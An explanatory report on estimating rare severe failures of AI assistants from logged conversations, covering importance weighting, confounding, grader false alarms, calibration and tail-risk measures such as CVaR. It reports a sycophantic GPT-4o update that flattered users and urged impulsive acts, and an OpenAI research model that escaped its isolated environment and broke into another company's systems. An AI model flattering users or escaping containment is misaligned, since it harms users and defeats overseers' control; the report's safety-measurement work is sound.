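# Choosing an AI assistant's behaviour from logged traffic to reduce rare severe failures

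## What it means to choose an assistant's behaviour from logs

Choosing an AI assistant's behaviour from logged traffic means using records of past conversations to decide how the assistant should respond in future, before anyone tries the new behaviour on users. These logs contain what people wrote, what the assistant answered and sometimes a sign of the outcome, such as a thumbs-down or a complaint. Statisticians use the term off-policy evaluation for the general task of estimating how one decision rule would perform from data that a different rule produced. The basic technique goes back at least to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, as Agarwal and Kakade note in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (2019). Firms that run recommender systems use off-policy evaluation to judge new recommendation rules before any live test.

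This report considers a narrower case, in which a developer has an assistant in service and a proposed change to it, such as an added instruction that makes it more careful. The change is meant to make the worst failures rarer, such as replies that talk a sick person out of seeing a doctor. The developer has many past conversations but isn't allowed to try the change on users.

Choosing behaviour from logs is hard for two reasons. The logs only show what followed the reply the assistant gave, so nobody knows what would have followed a different one. And if a failure occurs in one conversation in ten thousand, even a big log contains few examples of it.

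### Why developers restrict live tests

Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, in which they assign some users to the new version at random and compare their results with everyone else's. When the outcome is a severe failure, the test measures it by counting injured people. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) mentions cost, ethics and the welfare of the people involved as reasons to avoid online experiments, and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same difficulty.

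The rarer a severe failure is, the more conversations a test needs to detect a change in its rate. Suppose the present assistant fails severely in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the new version does so twice as often. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly 235,000 conversations with each version. About 47 of those with the new version would end in a severe failure.

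Companies also require formal reviews before releasing a model to the public. OpenAI described its own process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release to outsiders, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI tightened these rules after one of its research models got out of an isolated computing environment in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has also delayed models that did not yet meet its standards, GPT-6.1 Astra among them.

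Under such a regime, a model can be tested on the public only after final approval, so the evidence for approving it must come from elsewhere, partly from logs. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that before employees may use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI reruns recorded sessions of its coding assistant Codex to measure how the model tends to behave. OpenAI then considers what employees see in daily use when deciding whether to release the model.

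Privacy also restricts the use of both logs and live tests, since someone or something has to read what users wrote. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a study of logged ChatGPT traffic, used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data for improving models, removed identifying details and reported aggregates. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude through a privacy-preserving tool. They could look only at single transcripts and mostly could not see what users did after a conversation ended.

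### A live test that looked good

Even when a company runs a live test, the result can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt (the instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

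The update had done well in offline evaluations and in small A/B tests, which tracked users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

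The A/B result is less surprising because the test partly measured users' approval, which the training had also rewarded. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern at another company. They rated 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form, potential distortion of beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who leave feedback are not a random sample, and the study mostly rated the potential for harm, not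 actual harm. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, average approval could rise while this kind of failure becomes more common.

An average can hide rare severe failures even when it measures the right thing. Suppose we score the severity of each conversation's outcome from 0 (harmless) to 100 (a severe failure). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, severe failures add 0.01 to average severity. A change that cuts the rate to 1 in 40,000 lowers their contribution to 0.0025, a reduction of 0.0075. If the same change also makes one conversation in fifty slightly irritating, at one point of severity each, it adds 0.02. Average severity then rises by 0.0125, even though the change prevents three out of four severe failures. A developer who cares about those failures needs to measure the worst outcomes separately, for example with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average severity of the worst small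 fraction of conversations.

### Policies, weights and the reweighting identity

A context is all the information the assistant has when it responds: the conversation so far, its standing instructions, and any documents the user supplied. An action is what the assistant does next. Developers can define actions coarsely, as modes of response such as "answer directly" or "hand over to a person", or finely, as the exact text of the reply. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the assistant picks an action in a given context. The candidate policy is the one someone is considering deploying, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in context $x$. The same probability under the logging policy, which was running when the logs were made, is $\mu(a \mid x)$.

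Each record then consists of a context, an action and a severity. The probability $\mu(a \mid x)$ with which the logging policy chose the recorded action is the record's propensity. Dividing the candidate's probability by the propensity gives the importance weight:

$$w(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}$$

Agarwal and Kakade sometimes call this ratio the "propensity score", a name that statisticians more often give to the probability in its denominator. If the candidate would take some action five times as often as the logging policy did, each record of that action gets a weight of five, so it counts as five records.

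The weights make old data describe a new policy on average, and the proof takes one line. Let $S$ be severity, let $f$ be any function of it, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of meeting context $x$. Averaging the weighted values over conversations under the logging policy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\,w\,f(S)\,] = \sum_x p(x) \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[f(S) \mid x,a] = \sum_x p(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[f(S) \mid x,a] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(S)].$$

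The propensity cancels, leaving the average under the candidate. With $n$ records, the estimate is the sum of $w_i f(s_i)$ divided by $n$. This estimates the candidate's average severity if $f(S)$ is severity itself, or its rate of severe failure if $f(S)$ is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues apply the same weighting at every severity level at once to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, from which they can compute CVaR and many other measures.

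The cancellation works only where the propensity is above zero. Overlap is the condition that the logging policy could have taken every action the candidate would take, that is, $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. Without overlap, a candidate can look safe because it takes actions that the logging policy never took. Those actions have no records, so they add nothing to the sum, and on a scale where 0 means harmless, this has the same effect as scoring them harmless.

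Agarwal and Kakade show that if the two policies systematically disagree on a fraction ε of contexts, an error of the order of ε is in general unavoidable. A gap in one context out of a thousand hardly matters for estimating average user satisfaction, but it can make an estimate useless for a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000, because the unseen thousandth could by itself contain ten times as many failures as all the rest. When the action is a whole generated text, overlap usually fails, for practical purposes, in almost every context.

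Comparing two policies requires slightly less data coverage than evaluating one alone. In *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026), the data need to cover only the actions on which the new and production policies differ, because the other actions cancel out in the comparison. Evaluating a change that affects only medical questions therefore requires overlap only on those questions.

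The identity also assumes that future contexts will resemble past ones, and that an action in a given context leads to the same outcomes whichever policy chose it. The second assumption fails when something missing from the log influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates the summary highly. Some of the effect of the reader's taste is then mistaken for an effect of the model. With safety, the bias could run the other way. If anxious users tend to switch on a cautious mode themselves, that mode will get the hardest conversations and look worse than it is. Assigning modes at random removes the problem.

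### One million conversations

In this example, an assistant has three modes: it answers directly, answers under a cautious instruction, or hands the conversation over to a person. For one million conversations, the developer's system picked the mode at random, with the same probabilities in every context. Severe failures occur in 1 in 10,000 direct answers and 1 in 40,000 cautious ones. The failure rate of handovers is unspecified.

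| Mode | Propensity | Records | Severe failures expected | Weight for "always cautious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.90 | 900,000 | 90 | 0 |
| Cautious answer | 0.08 | 80,000 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Handover | 0.02 | 20,000 | open | 0 |

The candidate policy, "always cautious", picks the cautious mode with probability 1, so each cautious record gets a weight of 1/0.08 = 12.5 and every other record gets 0. The weights add up to one million, as they should. If the log contains exactly two severe failures among the cautious answers, the estimated failure rate is 2 × 12.5 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 40,000, which is correct.

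But the estimate depends on only two conversations with severe failures. There is about one chance in seven that the 80,000 cautious records contain no severe failures, which would make the estimated rate zero. There is about the same chance that they contain four or more, which would make the policy look at least twice as dangerous as it is. The estimate is this imprecise even though overlap holds perfectly, the assignment is random and the log is large. By contrast, the estimate for "always direct" would use 900,000 records, each with a weight of about 1.11, and would draw on some 90 failures.

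### What else the developer has besides logs

Developers who have only the logs can reweight them, but can evaluate only policies whose actions the logging policy sometimes took. In the example, they can evaluate any mixture of the three modes, including mixtures that depend on the topic, but not a fourth mode added after the logs were collected.

Most companies that build their own models can also run the candidate offline. They can feed it the openings of logged conversations and collect its new replies, a procedure called replay. Replay therefore also works for a fourth mode. It cannot show how users would have reacted, because no user received the new reply, so a grader (a person or another model) has to assign its severity. Jin and Syrgkanis distinguish generating the output that a model would have produced from scoring that output without bias. In their set-up, which covers single replies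 but not long exchanges, a simulator generates the output and a randomised experiment provides the unbiased scores.

Replay also keeps the old prompts, but people may write different ones to a different assistant. If an assistant becomes more cautious, for example, some users might learn to phrase risky questions more innocently, and no old log would contain those phrasings. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a comparison on existing prompts and a live A/B test as estimates of different quantities. The two are guaranteed to lead to the same decision only if the shift in prompts meets a certain condition, and the company has to argue that it does.

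A developer may also have permission to run a small live experiment. In Jin and Syrgkanis's analysis, the experiment and the simulator together are enough to recover each model's true average quality, and the large observational log only makes the estimate more precise. The log has this secondary role when users chose the model themselves. The log in the example used random assignment, so it is already a large experiment on the three modes it contains. Past logs can also help to design the new experiment. In *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design*, the developer uses them to decide how often to try each action, then fixes those probabilities before looking at any new outcome.

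According to Jin and Syrgkanis, such experiments stay small because randomising the model disrupts people's use of the product. With 20,000 conversations in each arm, the developer in the example should expect two severe failures from direct answers and 0.5 from cautious answers, which is far too few to compare the rates. The developer could still use the 40,000 conversations to check whether users have begun to write differently and whether the grader's scores agree with what happened to real people.

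## Recording the logs and scoring how severe each failure was

Logs kept for billing and debugging can lack what a developer needs for reweighting. The missing details are hard to recover later, so the developer should decide what to save before collecting any data.

| What each record needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full context: the conversation, standing instructions, documents, tool results and any stored facts about the user | Nobody can work out what the candidate would have done, and the missing part may have influenced both the reply and the outcome |
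| Versions of the model, the system prompt and any router | The records mix several logging policies, and a change in the failure rate has several possible causes |
| The action: the mode of response and the exact reply | The developer cannot tie a failure to the decision that led to it |
| The propensity of that action | The developer has to guess the importance weights |
| The outcome, and whether anyone observed one | A conversation with no feedback looks like a harmless one |

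Versions matter because companies keep adjusting a model after its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the full paper on OpenAI's study of logged ChatGPT traffic, tracked how often models misbehaved over time. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. But OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during those periods, so the cause of the variation is uncertain.

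Propensities are easy to save at the time of each response, which avoids the errors that come from estimating them later. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach that seven students used. They had to estimate afterwards how likely the coach had been to use a tool, such as web search, in each situation. By a standard measure of calibration, their estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average. In the three-mode example, an error of 4 percentage points could double the estimated failure rate. The cautious mode had a propensity of 0.08, and if the developer estimated 0.04 instead, each cautious record would get a weight of 25 rather than 12.5.

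The students also left 20% of the coach's replies unrated. Ozolcer and Bae therefore modelled which replies were likely to get a rating and weighted the ratings accordingly. This helps only if the recorded information explains who gives ratings.

### When the choice of model depends on the user

Statisticians use the term confounding for the bias described earlier, in which the reason for choosing a model also affects the outcome. Users can cause it, and so can companies that send difficult conversations to a particular model.

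OpenAI began testing such a router in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system may switch to a different model for a single message when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also mentions re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models.

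To see what this does to a log, suppose that a careful model fails a quarter as often as the default model in every kind of conversation. The default model fails severely in 1 in 1,000 conversations with distressed users and 1 in 100,000 others. One user in a hundred is distressed, and the router sends 90% of distressed users and 1% of everyone else to the careful model. One million conversations would then look like this:

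| | Careful model: conversations | Expected failures | Default model: conversations | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed users | 9,000 | 2.25 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Other users | 9,900 | 0.02 | 980,100 | 9.8 |
| Everyone | 18,900 | 2.27 (1 in 8,300) | 981,100 | 10.8 (1 in 91,000) |

The careful model is four times safer than the default for every user, but it appears eleven times as dangerous. The developer can recover the fourfold difference by comparing users for whom the router had the same signal, provided that the log contains that signal and the router sent some users of each kind to each model. If users chose the model themselves, their reasons may not appear in any log.

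### Combining a log with an experiment and a simulator

Jin and Syrgkanis can still compare models in this situation by combining a small randomised experiment with a simulator. The large log only makes the comparison more precise.

Let $X$ be the context, $A$ the model, $M$ its output and $Y$ the outcome, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average outcome in the experiment when output $m$ appears in context $x$. Their theorem states that the average outcome of model $a$ in context $x$ is

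$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\left[\,r^*(x,M)\,\right].$$

The developer runs the model on the context, scores each output by how it did in the experiment, and averages the scores.

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- The simulator produces the outputs that the live model would, and only outputs that could also have occurred in the experiment.
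- A given output has the same effect on a given user in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
- The user's hidden state, such as their mood or taste, affects the output only through the recorded context.
- The experiment covers the same mix of contexts as the users the developer cares about.

The proof relies on random assignment, which makes the model independent of the user's hidden state. The output depends only on the context and the model, so among people in the experiment with the same context, those who get one output do not differ systematically from those who get another. The average outcome among those who get a given output is therefore a fair score for that output.

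The assumption about hidden state is another reason to save the full context. It fails if the live model had access to a user's stored preferences and the simulator doesn't. It also generally fails in long exchanges, where the user keeps reacting to the model's replies.

The log is useful because a small experiment gives only a noisy estimate of $r^*$. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating it, from ignoring the log to relying on it entirely. The methods in between use the log to learn which features of a text matter, correct predictions from the log with experimental data, or pool the two datasets. They measured regret, the quality a developer loses by picking the model the estimates favour in each context instead of the best one.

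In the summarisation benchmark, 20 systems each summarised 48 news articles, and a language model graded the summaries. Pooling did best on average over 48 settings. With 2,000 log records and only 20 experimental outcomes, regret was 0.0128 for pooling and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental outcomes, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121. When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the outcome to something closer to pass or fail, regret rose for every method, and the experiment alone beat pooling on average (0.0376 against 0.0423). Severe failures are also close to pass or fail, which is a reason not to rely too much on the log.

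The coding benchmark used patches that AI agents had written for real bugs. Each patch's outcome combined whether it fixed the bug with other qualities, such as its size and focus. Features learned from the log's patch statistics helped when fixing the bug had little weight in the outcome. Once that weight passed about 0.25, methods that used logged outcomes directly did better. The patch statistics could predict whether a patch was neat but were of little use for predicting whether it worked. A safety team could make the same mistake by relying on reply length or user ratings, which are easy to log but may have little to do with severe harm.

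Both benchmarks used real outputs, but the researchers created the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling them. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised trial before any deployment decision. The theorem also holds if $Y$ records only whether a severe failure occurred, but a small experiment will rarely contain enough failures to show which outputs cause them.

### Scoring severity when almost everything is harmless

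Most users never report an outcome, so developers usually have a language model grade each conversation against written criteria. Williams and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 Thinking to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In GPT-5.4's traffic, they measured rates of about 4 per 100,000 replies for self-harm and 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts.

After a failure is given a label such as "self-harm", someone still has to score its severity from 0 to 100, and that score affects every later estimate of the tail. Experts won't always agree on the score. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable.

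A bigger problem is that even a very accurate grader produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a severe failure, and the grader catches them all but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. In one million conversations, it flags 10 severe failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

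These errors can account for most of the estimated tail. Suppose that real failures have severity 100, everything else has severity 0, and the grader gives every flagged conversation 100. The worst 0.1% of the million is 1,000 conversations. Their true average severity is 1, because only ten of them are failures, but the average estimated from the grader's scores is 100.

False alarms also make policies harder to compare. A candidate that halves the true failure rate removes five of the 1,010 flags, much less than the random variation of about 30. If the candidate's style also makes false alarms 10% more common, it adds 100 flags and looks more dangerous than the policy it would replace.

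One remedy is to subtract the expected false alarms. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures rule-breaking content with a language model as the grader. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $r$ the share of real violations that the grader catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the measured rate is

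$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}.$$

This correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works well if the developer knows $f$ accurately. In the example, a relative error of 1% in $f$ is as large as the failure rate. To estimate $f$ to within 1%, people would have to check about ten million harmless conversations.

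### Reviewing the flags, and what the grader missed

Checking only the flags takes far less time. At five minutes each, a person could review all 1,010 in about 84 hours. If the reviewer confirms 95% of the real failures and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, the confirmed set holds about 9.5 real failures and 10 false ones. Real failures then make up about half of the set, compared with 1% of the original flags. If the reviewer wrongly confirms only 0.1% of the false alarms, the share rises to about 90%.

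But a reviewer may make more mistakes on flagged conversations than on ordinary ones. Dobi and colleagues found that the false positives at Pinterest were usually borderline cases, which people also disagree about. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, only about 9% of the confirmed failures are real.

False alarms can also follow a pattern that makes them easier to find. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model and a person both checked 300 generated texts for sensitive diagnoses. They agreed on 85% of the texts, but 19 of the model's 51 positive verdicts were wrong. In 15 of those 19, the model had cited only symptoms as evidence, so the researchers checked such verdicts by hand.

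Reviewing only flagged conversations misses any failure the grader didn't flag. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The grading model often detected problems of this kind. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mishandled order confirmations or shopping carts, but it filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its criteria covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. These scores had no effect on the gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

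Many of the defects also depended on several turns of the conversation. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asked to confirm the order. A grader that looks only at the tone of the last reply would miss the danger. If the grader flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen correction can't estimate how many failures were missed.

Finding failures the grader missed requires reading some unflagged conversations, but uniform random sampling is inefficient. If the grader had missed 5 of the 10 failures in the example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would have only about a 5% chance of containing one. Dobi and colleagues use a risk score that takes little compute to sample risky items more often, while giving every item some chance of selection. They then weight each item by the inverse of that chance, as in importance weighting, and their method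 has the same weakness. A failure with a low risk score will probably be left out of the sample, and if it is sampled, its large weight can dominate the estimate.

### Calibrating a cheap grader

A grader may also score everything too high or too low. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a way to correct this with a small number of expensive labels. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected replies from five policies:

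- the base policy, Llama 3.3 70B
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a changed system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers

A cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the quality of every reply. GPT-5 provided the expensive labels, which a company would typically get from human experts, so the benchmark measures how well one model's scores can substitute for another's. This method needs no importance weights because every policy generated new replies to the prompts.

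The researchers gave their method the expensive labels for only part of the data, in some cases as little as 5%. They used these labels to fit a curve that converts the cheap score into the expected expensive one and never falls as the cheap score rises. One version also accounted for reply length, because language models often give long answers higher scores.

Without this calibration, none of the 95% confidence intervals for a policy's average quality contained the true value in 50 repetitions. More data would not have helped, since it only narrows the interval around the wrong number. After calibration, with an allowance for uncertainty in the calibration curve, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. The raw scores were better at ranking policies than at estimating their average quality. They put 91% of pairs of policies in the right order, compared with 94% after calibration.

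A curve fitted to one policy's replies may not suit another's. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend using roughly 50 to 200 expensive labels per candidate to audit whether the calibrated scores are right on average. The unhelpful policy failed this audit because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method would not report an absolute score for it. The other three candidates passed. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini failed the audit when it judged its own work.

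### What a correct average leaves open about the tail

Landesberg and Narayan say that their audit does not rule out errors in subgroups or in the tails. Suppose the grader gives a severity of 0 to a kind of failure that deserves 100 and occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. This error lowers the average severity score by only 0.01 points, and an audit of 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of including at least one such failure.

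Calibration can itself hide the tail, because it replaces each severity with an average. In the example with 1,010 flags, the ten real failures and the 1,000 false alarms all have the same grader score, so each gets a calibrated severity of about 1. This gives nearly the right answer for the worst 0.1% of conversations. For the worst 1 in 100,000, which is ten conversations, the true average is 100 and the calibrated one is still about 1. In general, if $S$ is the true severity and $G$ the grader's score, then

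$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid G]\big) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_q(S),$$

so perfectly calibrated scores can understate CVaR but never overstate it.

The fitted curve is also flat beyond the range of scores in the labelled sample, so if a candidate's worst replies fall outside that range, it treats them like the worst replies in the sample. Landesberg and Narayan take more than 5% of scores outside the labelled range as a warning sign, a threshold that a failure occurring once in 10,000 conversations would never reach.

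They suggest a stricter audit that checks each tenth of the score range separately, but tenths are still too coarse here. The top tenth of a million conversations would contain 100,000, with perhaps ten real failures among them. A developer who cares about the worst 0.1% needs expert labels from that 0.1%, so must sample high-scoring conversations more often than others.

The developer must then weight the labels back to the normal mix of traffic before fitting the curve. In one of Landesberg and Narayan's tests, 51% of the cases were positive. When they calibrated on a sample with 30% positives, the estimate was 0.14 too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed nearly unbiased in the same test, although it was much less precise when the two samples matched.

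### Harm that never reaches the record

Graders can only score what is in the log. If an assistant talks someone out of seeing a doctor, the illness may get worse months after the last message. The logged conversation may look calm and friendly, and the user may have given it a thumbs-up. Other risks emerge only across several conversations. OpenAI calls recognising them "a difficult, long-term challenge", because the signals can be subtle and spread over many messages. Linking a user's conversations through a pseudonym would help find some of these cases, but it would reduce the user's privacy.

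Some people leave after a bad experience without rating it or complaining. Dobi and colleagues found that the measured prevalence of violations at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A developer who treats every conversation without a complaint as harmless will therefore miss much of the harm.

Finally, Williams and colleagues' dataset excludes users who had opted out of data use, temporary chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and traffic from the API and Codex. People may well prefer a temporary chat for the subjects where a bad answer does the most damage. For technical reasons, the dataset also excludes conversations with attached files, which would include a patient asking about a scan or a blood test.

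Reweighting cannot fill these gaps, but the developer can calculate how much they might matter. If the missing traffic is 20% of the total and fails five times as often as the logged traffic, the overall failure rate is 1.8 times the rate in the log.

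## Choosing a measure of tail risk

Once each conversation has a severity score, the developer needs to reduce a policy's distribution of scores to one number. The average can hide rare severe failures, so the usual choices are measures from finance, where banks and regulators use them to decide how much capital a risky position needs. Finance papers mostly count gains as positive, so the formulas below reverse the sign so that a higher number is always worse.

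Let $S$ be the severity of a random conversation under some policy. Let $q$ be the tail fraction, the share of worst conversations that the developer wants to examine. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the severity that only a fraction $q$ of conversations exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_q(S) = \min\{s : \Pr(S > s) \le q\}.$$

Some papers write CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $q$, as CVaR at level 0.99, which means $q = 0.01$. Entropic risk uses all conversations, but weights them very unequally:

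$$\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(S) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda S}\right], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The exponential makes severe outcomes count for far more than mild ones, and the logarithm converts the result back to the severity scale. As Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, entropic risk rises with $\lambda$. It is close to the average severity when $\lambda$ is small and approaches the worst possible severity when $\lambda$ is large.

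In a hypothetical example, policy P causes harm of severity 10 in 1% of conversations, and policy Q causes harm of severity 100 in 0.1%. All their other conversations are harmless.

| Measure | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| VaR, q = 1% | 0 | 0 |
| VaR, q = 0.1% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, q = 1% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, q = 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
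| Entropic risk, λ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 31 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 1 | 5.4 | 93 |

The policies have the same average severity and the same CVaR at 1%. Q's worst 1% of conversations consists of 0.1% of all conversations with severity 100 and 0.9% with severity 0, which average 10. If no more than a fraction $q$ of conversations do any harm under either policy, CVaR at $q$ is the average severity of all conversations divided by $q$, so it ranks the policies as the average does. To single out the most severe failures, the developer has to choose a $q$ smaller than the share of conversations with milder failures.

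VaR at 0.1% makes Q look safer than P. Only 0.1% of Q's conversations cause any harm, so its VaR is 0 no matter how severe that harm is.

Entropic risk with $\lambda = 0.1$ separates the policies by a factor of more than 180. Inside the exponential average, one conversation of severity 100 adds as much as about 12,800 conversations of severity 10. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it adds as much as 16 such conversations, compared with 10 in the plain average. Choosing $\lambda$ is therefore an ethical judgement about how many moderate harms are as bad as one severe harm.

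A high $\lambda$ also makes the result depend heavily on the grader. If one expert scores a failure at 80 and another scores it at 100, the higher score adds 7.4 times as much to the exponential average at $\lambda = 0.1$, but only 1.25 times as much to the average behind CVaR.

### Three ways to calculate CVaR

The most direct method is to sort the conversations by severity and average the worst fraction $q$. With 1,000 conversations and $q$ = 0.25%, the tail contains 2.5 conversations, so the two worst get full weight and the third worst gets half weight.

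A common shortcut for computing CVaR is to average the severity of all conversations above VaR, but this is only reliable if severity varies continuously. For policy Q at $q$ = 1%, VaR is 0 and the conversations above it average 100, but CVaR is 10. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to distributions with jumps, including this one and that of any finite sample.

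In an earlier paper, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), Rockafellar and Uryasev had calculated CVaR by minimising over a trial threshold $z$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(S) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(S - z,\, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

A small increase in $z$ raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by $\Pr(S > z)/q$ times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction $q$ of conversations have $S > z$, so the minimum occurs at VaR. For policy P at $q$ = 0.1%, the expression equals 100 at $z = 0$, 55 at $z = 5$, 10 at $z = 10$ and 20 at $z = 20$. The minimising $z$ is VaR and the minimum value is CVaR, and both are 10 here. The formula suits logged data because, for a fixed $z$, it contains only an ordinary average, to which the developer can apply importance weights.

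CVaR is also the highest average severity that can result from a limited change in the mix of conversations:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(S) = \max_v\, \mathbb{E}[\,vS\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le v \le \frac{1}{q}, \quad \mathbb{E}[v] = 1.$$

The weights $v$ make some conversations more common and others rarer. An imaginary opponent chooses them to make the average severity as high as possible, whereas importance weights follow from a particular candidate policy. With $q$ = 1%, the opponent can make any conversation up to 100 times as common. Under policy Q, this would raise the share of conversations with severe failures from 0.1% to 10%, giving an average severity of 10.

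Today's CVaR is also an upper bound on average severity if the mix of conversations changes after deployment, as long as none becomes more than $1/q$ times as common. The bound doesn't cover kinds of conversation that never occurred before, because reweighting past conversations can't introduce them.

### The four axioms of coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. They called a measure with all four "coherent". For a measure $\rho$ and severities $S$ and $S'$, the properties are:

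- Monotonicity: if $S \le S'$ in every conversation, then $\rho(S) \le \rho(S')$. An assistant that never does worse than another in any conversation can't be riskier.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(S + c) = \rho(S) + c$. If a new warning annoys every user by one point of severity, the risk rises by one point.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(tS) = t\,\rho(S)$ for $t > 0$. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–1 divides every policy's risk by 100 and leaves the ranking alone.
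- Subadditivity: $\rho(S + S') \le \rho(S) + \rho(S')$. If one team measures medical harm and another measures privacy harm in the same conversations, the risk of the total harm is at most the sum of their two figures.

Variance, a common measure of risk in other settings, fails monotonicity. An assistant that caused harm of severity 100 in every conversation would have a variance of 0, lower than that of a usually harmless assistant.

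CVaR has all four properties. Subadditivity follows from the worst-case formula. If the weights $v$ maximise the weighted average of the total harm $S + S'$, that average is $\mathbb{E}[vS] + \mathbb{E}[vS']$, where the first term is at most the CVaR of $S$ and the second is at most the CVaR of $S'$.

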